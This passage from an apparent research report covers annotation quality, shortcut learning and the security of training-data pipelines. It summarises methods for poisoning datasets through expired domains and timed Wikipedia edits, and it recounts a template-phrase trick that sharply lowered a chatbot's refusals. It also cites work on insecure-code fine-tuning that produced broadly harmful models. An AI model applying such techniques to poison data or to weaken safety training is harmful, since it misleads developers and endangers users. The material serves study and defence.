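Workers paid to label data may use a language model to do it. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts, and it was 99% accurate in tests. It classified 21 of the workers' 46 summaries (46%) as written by a language model, or 15 (33%) with a stricter threshold. It flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

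That sample was small, and summarising a long text is an unusually tempting task to give to a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran privacy surveys with 250 people in the summer of 2025. From signs such as pasted text, they suspected that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk had used language models, though they could not confirm individual cases. When they asked a separate Prolific group not to use AI, they found no suspected use. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

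Many researchers may not notice when crowd workers submit answers written by a language model. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for written answers said they had seen such answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed them. Six of the 44 had kept these answers in their data without treating them differently.

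All three studies concern written answers. A worker who asks a chatbot which label to choose only has to click on that label, which leaves no pasted text or writing style to detect. The rate of chatbot use in labelling tasks could be higher or lower than the studies report.

Even moderate chatbot use by annotators would weaken majority voting. The earlier calculation for colluding annotators also applies here. If 40% of annotators submit the same chatbot's answer, and the team assigns three annotators at random to each item, at least two of the three will submit that answer on 35% of items, which settles the vote. The team might take this agreement as a sign of quality.

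### What model annotation does well

The case for model annotation is that it is fast, cheap at scale and often about as good as human annotation. In the search-results study, some models agreed with human judges about as well as people agree with each other. In Yang and Wang's essay experiment, the best model's scores correlated at 0.73 with those of trained raters.

Whether a model is worth using depends on the task. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with simple rules for cleaning online shop data, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The model did no better than counting shared words at matching listings of the same product (0.948 against 0.950). It did much better at finding products with the wrong brand label (0.833 against 0.721), because it could draw on outside knowledge of how brands are related. The same kind of knowledge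 caused the errors with celebrities' names.

A model applies its instructions more consistently than a tired or distracted person would, but it also repeats its mistakes consistently. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that companies may change their online models without notice, so the first and second halves of a dataset could have different errors. It adds that preparing and testing prompts takes time, and that human annotation can still be cheaper for small projects.

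### Checking a model's labels

The most direct check is to have trusted people label a random sample. The team should examine the errors separately for each important group, since overall accuracy would not have revealed the difference between the two drugs in Yang and Wang's simulation. Small groups need extra checks, because a random sample of 500 will contain only about ten members of a group that makes up 2% of the dataset.

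Human annotators can make the same mistakes as the model. An annotator who recognises Sheryl Crow's name may also label her a musician, so the instructions have to ask whether the text supports the label. For texts about people, the team can hide the names from the model, which removed every unsupported occupation, age and country label in Wang and Song's experiment. Telling the model that the person was not the celebrity worked equally well for those labels, but it reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on clearly stated gender from 85.9% to 77.7%.

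Another check is to compare the answers of several unrelated models. Yang and Wang found that leading models gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions in a standard test, so comparing them would flag many errors for human review. In the celebrity experiment, two of the three models were right about occupations, and a majority vote would have corrected the third. But all three sometimes guessed a person's gender from the name when the text gave no evidence, and a vote could leave that error in place.

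Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, as *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI systems that carry out tasks, points out. It compared one model judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human annotators. The judge missed 24 of the 60 cases that people had labelled as successful attacks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.53 against the human labels, while pairs of people scored 0.85.

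A trusted sample can also correct a total or an average. Suppose a model labels 12% of 100,000 posts as abusive. The team has people label a random 500 of them, and they find 15% abusive where the model found 11%. The corrected estimate for the whole collection is

12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%.

If people and the model disagreed on 8% of the sample, an estimate combining the 500 human labels with the model's 100,000 has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 points using the human labels alone. The model's labels therefore improve precision, but far less than 100,000 more human labels would.

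Baumann and colleagues tested two more sophisticated corrections of this kind. Mixing human and model labels without correction led to false discoveries in 30% to 38% of cases where there was no real difference. With 100 human labels, one of the corrections reduced this to the intended 5%, while using only the human labels gave about 10%. However, the corrections made the analysis miss real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average, but about 20% were still wrong.

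These corrections are less useful for training data. They adjust an estimate about the whole collection but do not identify which of the 100,000 labels are wrong, so a classifier trained on those labels would still learn from the errors. To improve the labels, the team has to use the sample to find the kinds of items the model gets wrong, then change the model's instructions or send those items to people. The team should also check that the trusted annotators do not use a language model.

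## Tests on new data: what happens when training examples are too specific

McGraw and colleagues warned that a system trained on "too specific" examples will not generalise well, but they gave no evidence. Other researchers have since tested the idea, mostly by giving trained models new data that differ from the training data in a known way. The results support the warning in many cases but not all, partly because "too specific" can mean at least four things.

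### Four meanings of "too specific"

| What is too specific | Example | Does a random held-back test set reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised examples: the model stores individual cases instead of a rule | It recognises only the dogs it trained on | Usually, unless the test set contains copies of training pictures |
| Narrow coverage: the dataset leaves out cases that the model will meet | There are no pictures of puppies | No, because the test set has no puppies either |
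| Shortcuts: a feature predicts the label in the dataset but not in the wider world | Dogs are always on grass | No, because the shortcut also works on the test set |
| Annotators' habits: a few people write most of the examples | One prolific writer uses "never" only in false statements | No, because the same people wrote the test examples |

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Its size depends on where the new data come from. Suppose a model correctly classifies 99% of its training pictures, 95% of held-back pictures from the same collection, and 60% of pictures from a different collection. The gap is four percentage points within the collection and 39 points outside it. Randomly splitting one collection into training and test pictures can measure only the smaller gap.

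### Why a random split misses a shortcut

Suppose a held-back test set has 500 wolves and 500 huskies, with snow behind 475 of the wolves and 25 of the huskies. A model that decides based only on snow, answering "wolf" when it detects snow and "husky" otherwise, gets 950 of the 1,000 pictures right, or 95%. In a collection where half the pictures of each animal have snow, the same model scores 50%, no better than chance.

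A model that identified the animal itself and was right 90% of the time in any setting would be far more useful. But it would score five points lower on the held-back pictures, so a team that chose between the two by that score would pick the snow detector. A larger test set would only measure the misleading 95% more precisely.

The test set contains evidence of the fault, because the snow detector misclassifies all 25 wolves without snow and all 25 huskies with snow. A team would find the fault at once if it recorded the background of each picture and calculated accuracy separately for each combination of animal and background, but someone would have to suspect the background first.

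McGraw and colleagues cite a husky-and-wolf classifier that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained badly in 2016. Ribeiro's team chose training images of wolves with snow behind them and huskies without, to test whether explanations of a model's decisions would help people notice the fault. The classifier is good evidence that a model can learn the background, but not of how often this happens in ordinary datasets.

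Metadata can be a shortcut too. McGraw and colleagues call it a "hazardous feature" when it looks useful but makes generalisation worse, as in their example of stock photographs and memes. Metadata is easier to remove than snow because it is separate from the image, but deleting it may not be enough. Memes often have visible captions and signs of heavy compression that would also identify them.

### Sentence patterns tied to topics

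Language models can learn shortcuts from grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues studied syntactic templates, recurring sequences of parts of speech such as an adverb followed by a verb and a noun. If most geography questions in a training set follow one template, a model may link that template with geography and give less weight to what the words mean.

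To test what happens when training examples are too specific, researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own template, worded neutrally so that it would not reveal the topic. The researchers then tested the model on facts in their usual template and in one borrowed from another topic. For example, a fact about a country might appear in the template for artistic genres. The table gives the share of correct completions for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters.

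| Wording of the test sentence | Own topic's template | Another topic's template |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms, which change the meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The borrowed template more than halved the model's accuracy, although the fact was the same. With the usual template, antonyms made no difference, which suggests that the model relied little on meaning. Random words did make a difference, so the template alone was not enough. Size did not prevent the problem, since the one-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 93% to 42% when the wording was the same as in training.

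Real training data rarely tie topics to templates so perfectly. Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested existing models with prompts from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. On a tweet sentiment task with words replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2's accuracy was 85% with templates that suited the task and 48% with other templates. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% and 36%, respectively. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm that the model was trained on FlanV2.

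Some of the drop may also have occurred because the unfamiliar templates were harder. The study classed a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, so the model had already failed on every unfamiliar one. The study also did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

Memorisation affects language models as well. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhang and others in which models did better on public mathematics tests than on new questions of the same kind. The difference was larger for models that were more likely to reproduce examples from the public test.

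### How a shortcut becomes a security weakness

Average accuracy measures performance on inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker can choose the inputs. The snow detector is right 95% of the time on ordinary pictures but wrong every time someone deliberately photographs a wolf on grass. An attacker can discover this weakness by experimenting with the finished model or by counting which features accompany which labels in public training data, and nobody has to plant it as they would a backdoor.

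Shaib and colleagues showed that this can weaken a chatbot's safety training. The chat version of OLMo-2 refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When they began each request with a phrase typical of a training task in which the model had never needed to refuse, it refused only 2.5%.

Grammar explains only part of this result. When the researchers replaced the words of the phrase with synonyms but kept the template, the model refused 35.7% of requests, almost as many as before. A phrase from mathematics tasks made it refuse more often. An attacker would therefore have to find a phrase that worked. Fewer refusals also do not necessarily mean more useful answers to harmful requests.

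Metadata is even easier to attack. If a model relies on the camera details, editing a text field in the file may change its answer without altering any pixels.

An insider could also create a shortcut during dataset assembly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with restaurant reviews, keeping only positive reviews that mentioned the ambience and negative reviews that did not. In the resulting 4,038 training examples, every review that mentioned ambience was positive. Someone who controlled a filter could do the same without adding false labels or changing any text, and a reviewer who checked the examples one at a time would find nothing wrong.

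### Clues that annotators leave behind

Most of the classic tests date from 2018 to 2020 and used models that are now obsolete, but the test designs are still useful. Several concern natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning it could be true. To build large datasets for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

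In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on hypotheses without their premises, which should make the task impossible. The classifier still got 67% of the SNLI dataset right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of writing, it got about 53% right, compared with 35%.

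The workers had left clues, known as annotation artefacts. They often wrote contradictions by adding words such as "no" or "nobody", and neutral sentences by adding a reason. The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a sentence that follows and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a neutral one. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs that a hypothesis followed from its premise.

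Gururangan and colleagues then tested models that could read both sentences. The best model correctly labelled 93.4% of the SNLI test examples that the classifier without premises had got right, but only 72.7% of those the classifier had got wrong. Some of the examples the classifier got wrong may have been harder for other reasons, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the model relied on artefacts. It does show that the model's overall score of 86.5% depended heavily on examples that contained artefacts.

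Removing part of the input is an easy test for any team to run. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that models trained on incomplete inputs also did well on datasets for fact verification and reading comprehension. A high score proves that the data contain clues, but a low score doesn't rule them out, because a clue may depend on both parts of the input, such as how many words the two sentences share.

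Using a language model to write the examples does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers given only the hypothesis did well on model-written datasets too. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that different language models may produce similar clues.

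### Testing on new annotators

Artefacts can also come from one person's style. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) compares two ways of testing BERT, a language model from 2018. One used an ordinary random split, and the other used test examples from five people who had written none of the training examples.

The effect was strongest in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where a single annotator had written 24% of the examples. Accuracy on questions from new annotators was lower in all five tests, by 12 to 23 percentage points. The size of the largest drop is uncertain because that test set held only about 44 questions, or 0.8% of the 5,457. In CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI, accuracy fell in only about half the tests.

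Geva and colleagues tested whether models do worse on a new annotator's questions because those questions are harder. They held out the most productive annotators one at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. Accuracy on the person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so unfamiliar style had been a large part of the difficulty. Accuracy hardly changed in MultiNLI, which had 380 annotators and over 400,000 examples.

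### Cases built to break a shortcut

If researchers can guess a shortcut, they can write examples on which it gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models assumed a hypothesis was true if all its words appeared in the premise. Given the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", a model using this shortcut would correctly accept the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It would also wrongly accept "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words as the premise but reverses who paid whom.

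In MultiNLI, 2,158 training examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it, so learning the rule helped models fit the training data. McCoy and colleagues wrote a test set called HANS, with 30,000 examples covering this rule and two narrower versions of it. The four models they tested had all scored well on MultiNLI, but they mostly scored below 10% on HANS examples where the rules gave the wrong answer. Guessing would have given 50%. People recruited online averaged 76% on a sample from HANS. They made about as many mistakes where the rules gave the right answer as where they gave the wrong one, so their errors did not come from the same rules.

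This kind of test gives clearer evidence of a shortcut than a general fall in accuracy, because the model makes the specific mistakes that the shortcut would cause. However, it can detect only shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

### Fresh test sets

Accuracy on new data can fall for reasons other than the model having learned a shortcut. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

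They divided the increase in error into three parts. Let L be a model's error rate, S the old test set, S′ the new one, and D and D′ the populations of pictures from which they came. Then

L(S′) − L(S) = [L(S′) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(S)].

The bracket comparing S′ with D′ reflects chance in drawing the new sample, which was only about one point either way for ImageNet's 10,000 new pictures. The bracket comparing D′ with D reflects differences between the two populations. The bracket comparing D with S, called the adaptivity gap, arises when researchers tune their models to the old test set over many years.

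Such tuning does not seem to be the main cause, since it should have hurt the newest and most heavily tuned models the most. The models that did best on the old tests tended to lose the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidates, models scored almost as well as on the original ImageNet test.

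Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that much of the drop in accuracy came from how the new test set's creators had selected its pictures. They had based the selection on how often people agreed that a picture matched its label. After Engstrom's team measured this agreement again and corrected for statistical bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Small differences in how a test set is assembled can therefore look like a failure of the model.

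### Radiographs from other hospitals

In medicine, a shortcut can make a useless diagnostic system look accurate. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs, on data like those used for many published systems. The 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital, and the 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources could therefore indicate the diagnosis.

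The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Valencia in Spain. Simpler models did no better. One shortcut was the marker that shows the left or right side of the body, which looked different in the two sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

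Even a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that their models could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model could use sex as a clue and still pass the external test. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

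Examining the dataset can reveal some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each look for one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a classifier can separate positive pictures from negative ones, its property is a possible shortcut. The classifiers found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. A clean result applies only to the properties tested, because a check for sharpness would not find a telltale marker.

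### Where the warning is too strong

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) cites earlier work showing that neural networks can fit even arbitrary labels and still generalise. McGraw and colleagues' claim that a system that memorises its training data "will not generalize to new data" is therefore not always true. A perfect score on the training data is not enough to show that a model has failed to learn a useful rule.

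Memorisation may even be necessary. In Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), a model has memorised an example if it gives the right label after training on that example but probably would not have done so otherwise. One way to measure this is

P(correct label after training with the example) − P(correct label after training without it).

If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the difference is 0.8, which indicates strong memorisation. Feldman argues that memorisation can be the best way to learn rare cases, because there are too few examples to find a general rule.

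Suppose 1,000 rare dog breeds each make up 0.01% of all dog pictures, or 10% in total. In a random training set of 10,000 pictures, each breed appears once on average. About 37% of the breeds appear exactly once, and these will account for about 3.7% of new pictures. A model that treats every one-off example as noise could lose up to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy.

According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments with images and text support the theory, but it is unclear how well the theory applies to typical datasets, and memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, says that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones look statistically the same during training. A model that learns from single examples may therefore also learn a malicious label, and a filter that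 deletes unusual examples may remove examples from a minority group along with the errors.

Unbalanced data can also occasionally help. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained tiny models to decide whether the sum of a list of numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. This fails for 3, 8 and 2, because the largest number is even but the sum, 13, is odd. When the shortcut worked for half the training examples, none of the two-layer models learned the true rule well enough to get every adversarial test example right. When it worked for 90%, 77% of them did. One-layer models instead became stuck on the shortcut. The result gives some reason to doubt that balanced data are always best, but the task was too artificial to justify leaving shortcuts in a real dataset.

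Training on very specific examples can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. A team that fine-tunes a model on a narrow task should therefore test it on unrelated questions as well as on new examples of that task.

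### Which remedies work

Hiring more annotators reduces the influence of each one's habits, which may be why new annotators made so little difference in MultiNLI. But a classifier could still use clues in that dataset to get more than half the answers right without the premise. Hiring more people will not remove a habit they all pick up from the same instructions. Gururangan and colleagues suggest changing the instructions to encourage more varied writing, or using a simple model during collection to flag overused patterns.

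Splitting the data by source gives a more accurate measure of how a model will perform on new data. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test examples, and a medical team can similarly hold back all the data from one hospital. This requires a record of who or what produced each example. The test only measures the problem, and it won't detect a model's reliance on any clue that the sources share.

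Deleting examples that contain a clue can create a new clue. If a team removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear only in the other two classes, and the model can learn that "no" rules out a contradiction. Balancing the clue across the classes avoids this. In the wolf example, the team would add wolves on grass and huskies in snow until the background no longer predicted the animal.

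A gentler method gives examples with obvious clues less weight during training. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), removing this weighting lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. That figure may understate the benefit, because models can score well on SNLI's test set by using the same clues.

Counterexamples can have a much larger effect. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples in the style of HANS to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. BERT's score on the ordinary test rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%, but two of the older models lost 3.1 and 6.4 points. BERT also improved on a separate dataset of comparisons, so it had learned more than the new sentences. But when every passive sentence in the added examples was paired with a hypothesis that did not follow from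 it, BERT misclassified every passive example whose hypothesis did follow, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut.

Collecting data from more places helps only if the place does not predict the label. Adding a second hospital that supplies only COVID-19 patients would strengthen the shortcut, while one that supplies both patients and healthy people would weaken it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* similarly warns that more data may not prevent shortcuts, though less biased and more accurately annotated data can reduce them. DeGrave and colleagues found a large drop in performance even for models trained on images from a single region, so using similar sources does not guarantee against shortcuts either.

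When it is too late to change the training data, a developer can try to correct the finished model's answers. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each input so that the suspected shortcut changes, then take a weighted average of the original model's answers. If a review praises the ambience, for example, one version might not mention it. Their method performed almost as well as models fine-tuned on balanced data. However, they prove that the best weights depend on the training data and cannot, in general, be worked out from the finished model and unlabelled inputs alone.

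## Records from practice: incidents, annotation work and official guidance

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what the attacker could see and change. In practice, this depends on how companies organise annotation, how well they protect it, and what their software allows.

### Who handles the labels

Large developers buy much of their annotation from specialist companies such as Scale AI and Mercor. These companies recruit workers themselves or through platforms and subcontractors. Scale AI, for example, used two platforms it owned, Remotasks and Outlier. Hovde (2025) puts each leading developer's spending on annotation companies at roughly $1 billion a year. Her white paper, *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, comes from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

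The developer describes the data it wants, and the annotation company turns this into instructions. Workers label the items, reviewers approve or reject the results, and the company delivers the finished data. Arrangements vary, but access typically looks like this:

| Who | Usually sees | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The delivered data and some quality figures | The requirements, and anything after delivery |
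| Annotation company | The client's instructions, all labels and sometimes answers from unreleased models | Instructions, quality checks and all labels before delivery |
| Subcontractor or platform | The projects it staffs | Who does the work, and the labels its workers submit |
| Reviewer | Other people's labels in their own queue | Which labels pass |
| Worker | One item at a time, often without the client's name | Their own labels |

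The developer may know very little about the people at the bottom of this table. Hovde gives the example of Sapien, which was founded in Canada, has its headquarters in San Francisco and uses labellers around the world, particularly in China. The workers may also know very little about the developer. According to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human Jobs*, Mercor did not tell its recruits whose AI they were training. Withholding the client's name protects its secrets and makes it harder for a hostile worker to target a particular company.

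Working conditions can also affect the labels. Runyon (2025), in *Human Layer of AI*, lists low and unstable pay and pressure to work overtime to meet buyers' deadlines among the problems annotators face. These conditions give annotators a reason to rush or to ask a chatbot for the answers.

### How well the white paper's claims hold up

Hovde warns that foreign competitors could steal American data and trade secrets through annotation companies, sabotage American models with poisoned data, or dominate the market. Much of the evidence is second-hand. The spending figure comes from Time magazine, and the claim that annotation companies help build developers' training software rests on customer stories from Labelbox, which sells such services.

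The theft warning has some independent support, because documents that leaked from Scale AI in 2025 contained details of several clients' projects. Hovde cites no source or case for the sabotage warning. The experiments with false labels and reversed preferences show that sabotage is technically possible, but not that any government has tried it.

Hovde recommends requiring foreign investors in American annotation companies to notify the US government. That might stop a rival from buying access, but it would not have prevented the leak at Scale AI or the breach at Mercor, since neither resulted from foreign investment.

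### Leaks and breaches

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had been managing clients' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Ticong (2025) summarises the findings in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through 'Incredibly Janky' Document Practices*. The reporters reviewed 85 documents totalling thousands of pages. The documents included at least seven confidential manuals for work on Google's chatbot Bard, labelled audio clips for Meta, and a set of 700 prompts for improving xAI's chatbot. Scale AI said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of its documents.

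Some of the files were editable, so a stranger could have changed an instruction manual and led every annotator who followed it to produce false labels unknowingly. There is no report that anyone did this. Other files listed workers' email addresses beside comments such as "cheating", so a dishonest worker could have checked whether the company suspected them.

Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, explains that the Mercor breach began when a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services. The code collected login credentials until it was discovered, and was removed within hours of the discovery. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

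Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the breach had exposed clients' datasets remained unconfirmed when Nolan wrote. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that the breach had exposed job interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor disputes the claims.

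Insiders can also take data. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which Scale AI accused a former executive of downloading more than 100 confidential documents and sharing them with Mercor, his new employer. The allegation concerns business strategy rather than training data.

All of these reports are about people reading or copying information. Stolen credentials might also let an intruder change labels, depending on the account's permissions, but none of the reports describes an altered label.

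### Flaws in labelling software

CVAT and Label Studio are open-source programs for annotating data. Researchers have reported many security flaws in both, and public databases give each flaw a number beginning with "CVE".

Some of these flaws could have let an attacker change labels. OSV's *CVE-2026-44369* (2026) describes one in CVAT's annotation guides, the instructions that workers read before they start. Someone who could edit a guide could hide a script in it. The script would run with the privileges of anyone who opened the guide, such as a project manager, and CVAT would treat its actions as that person's own. Intruder, a security company, lists a similar flaw in which the script was hidden in the label itself. Later versions of CVAT fix both flaws. GitLab's advisory database describes a flaw in Label Studio that let a logged-in user take over another person's account with an injected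 script.

Automatic annotation was also vulnerable. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23045* (2025) reports that anyone with a CVAT account could run their own code in the part of the system that hosts certain tracking functions. These functions follow an object from frame to frame in a video, so an attacker could presumably have altered their annotations.

Other flaws mainly exposed data. OSV's *CVE-2026-85211* describes how a Label Studio user could read other organisations' files on the same system. OSV's *CVE-2026-85179* describes a flaw that let a user send annotation data to an outside address.

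The overall severity scores do not separate the two groups, since the CVAT guide flaw scores 8.5 out of 10 and the Label Studio file flaw 8.3. The scoring system also rates the effect on confidentiality (whether an attacker can read data) and integrity (whether an attacker can change data). Both flaws rate "high" for confidentiality, but the guide flaw also rates "high" for integrity, while the file flaw rates "none", at least within Label Studio itself. The integrity rating is therefore more useful than the overall score to a team worried about corrupted labels.

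A flaw with a low severity score can also weaken other defences. *CVE-2025-54573*, listed in OSV with a score of 4.3, let people open verified CVAT accounts with fake email addresses. Someone who opened 20 accounts this way could get around a limit on how many items each person may label.

There is no sign that these flaws led to attacks on training data. *cvat-ai Vulnerabilities*, an online tally, lists 16 CVAT flaws published since 2022, and none of them appears in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. But the catalogue omits flaws used only in attacks that nobody noticed. Many teams run their own copies of these programs, so a fix protects only those who install it.

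### False work for pay

The best-documented case of deliberately bad annotation seems to have been motivated by money. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an Inc. magazine investigation of a Scale AI programme that produced training data for Google. According to internal documents, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT between March 2023 and April 2024. Many were reportedly paid anyway, and some whom the company had removed came back by disguising their location. Clients wanted contributors with particular degrees, but a former manager said nobody checked whether they had them.

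Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had removed spam before delivering data to customers. If it did, little of the spam may have reached Google. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a blog post on casilli.fr, also refers to hiring without proper vetting, but it appears to rely on the same leaked documents. It also cites an Africa Uncensored investigation, which found that thousands of highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay. A client that paid for experts might therefore not have got them.

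The spammers got past the checks that would have had to stop a saboteur. Nothing suggests that they wanted to change what a model learned, so this was not data poisoning. A saboteur would be harder to notice, because plausible false labels are less conspicuous than gibberish.

### Why no confirmed sabotage is weak evidence

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone corrupting a commercial dataset's labels to change a model's behaviour. The nearest confirmed examples are web pages with deliberate errors, such as those Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl, but the pages' creators wrote the text and did not alter anyone's labels.

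How much we can infer from this silence depends on how likely such attacks are to become public. Suppose ten attacks had taken place, and the public had a 5% chance of learning about each. The chance of hearing about none would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the public had a 50% chance of learning about each, the chance of hearing about none would be only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

There are good reasons to think the true rate is low. The earlier experiments showed that a label-only backdoor barely affects ordinary accuracy and that reversed preferences look like honest disagreement. A company that did find false labels might blame careless workers, as Scale AI's lists of "cheating" contributors suggest, and would have little reason to tell the public. Breach laws generally require companies to report stolen personal data, but not wrong labels.

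Such attacks may also be rare. An extortion group like Lapsus$ makes money by threatening to publish what it has stolen, and secretly changing labels would earn it nothing. An attacker who wanted to influence a model might find it easier to put text on the web than to infiltrate an annotation company.

### What the security agencies recommend

The most detailed government guidance on protecting training data is *AI Data Security* (2025). The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It offers advice, mainly to organisations that use AI in their daily work, including government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

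The agencies treat poisoning of web data as a practical threat and describe two methods that researchers had studied by 2023. The first exploits large image datasets that list the web addresses of pictures instead of storing the pictures. If a site's owner lets its domain expire, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. The agencies estimate that an attacker could often buy enough domains to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. The second method exploits Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages at known times. An attacker could edit pages just before they are copied, leaving editors no time to reverse the changes. Researchers estimated that this could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

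Both figures describe possible attacks rather than observed ones. The agencies recommend checking downloaded images against a record made when the list was compiled and varying the order in which Wikipedia copies its pages.

Some of their other advice looks weaker in light of the experiments. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but the pretraining study described earlier found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough however much clean text there was. They say that an abrupt change in a model's performance is more likely to mean an attack and a gradual one is more likely to reflect natural changes in the data, but a backdoor may cause neither kind of change. They also recommend removing statistically unusual examples, which can remove members of a minority as well.

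### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

The agencies mainly propose keeping a record of where data came from and who has changed them. If a contractor delivers labels for 50,000 pictures and one line reads "picture 412: husky", the record would show where that label came from and who has changed it.

The contractor first computes the file's hash, the same kind of code teams can use to check a tokeniser file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. The developer computes the hash again on delivery. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed on the way.

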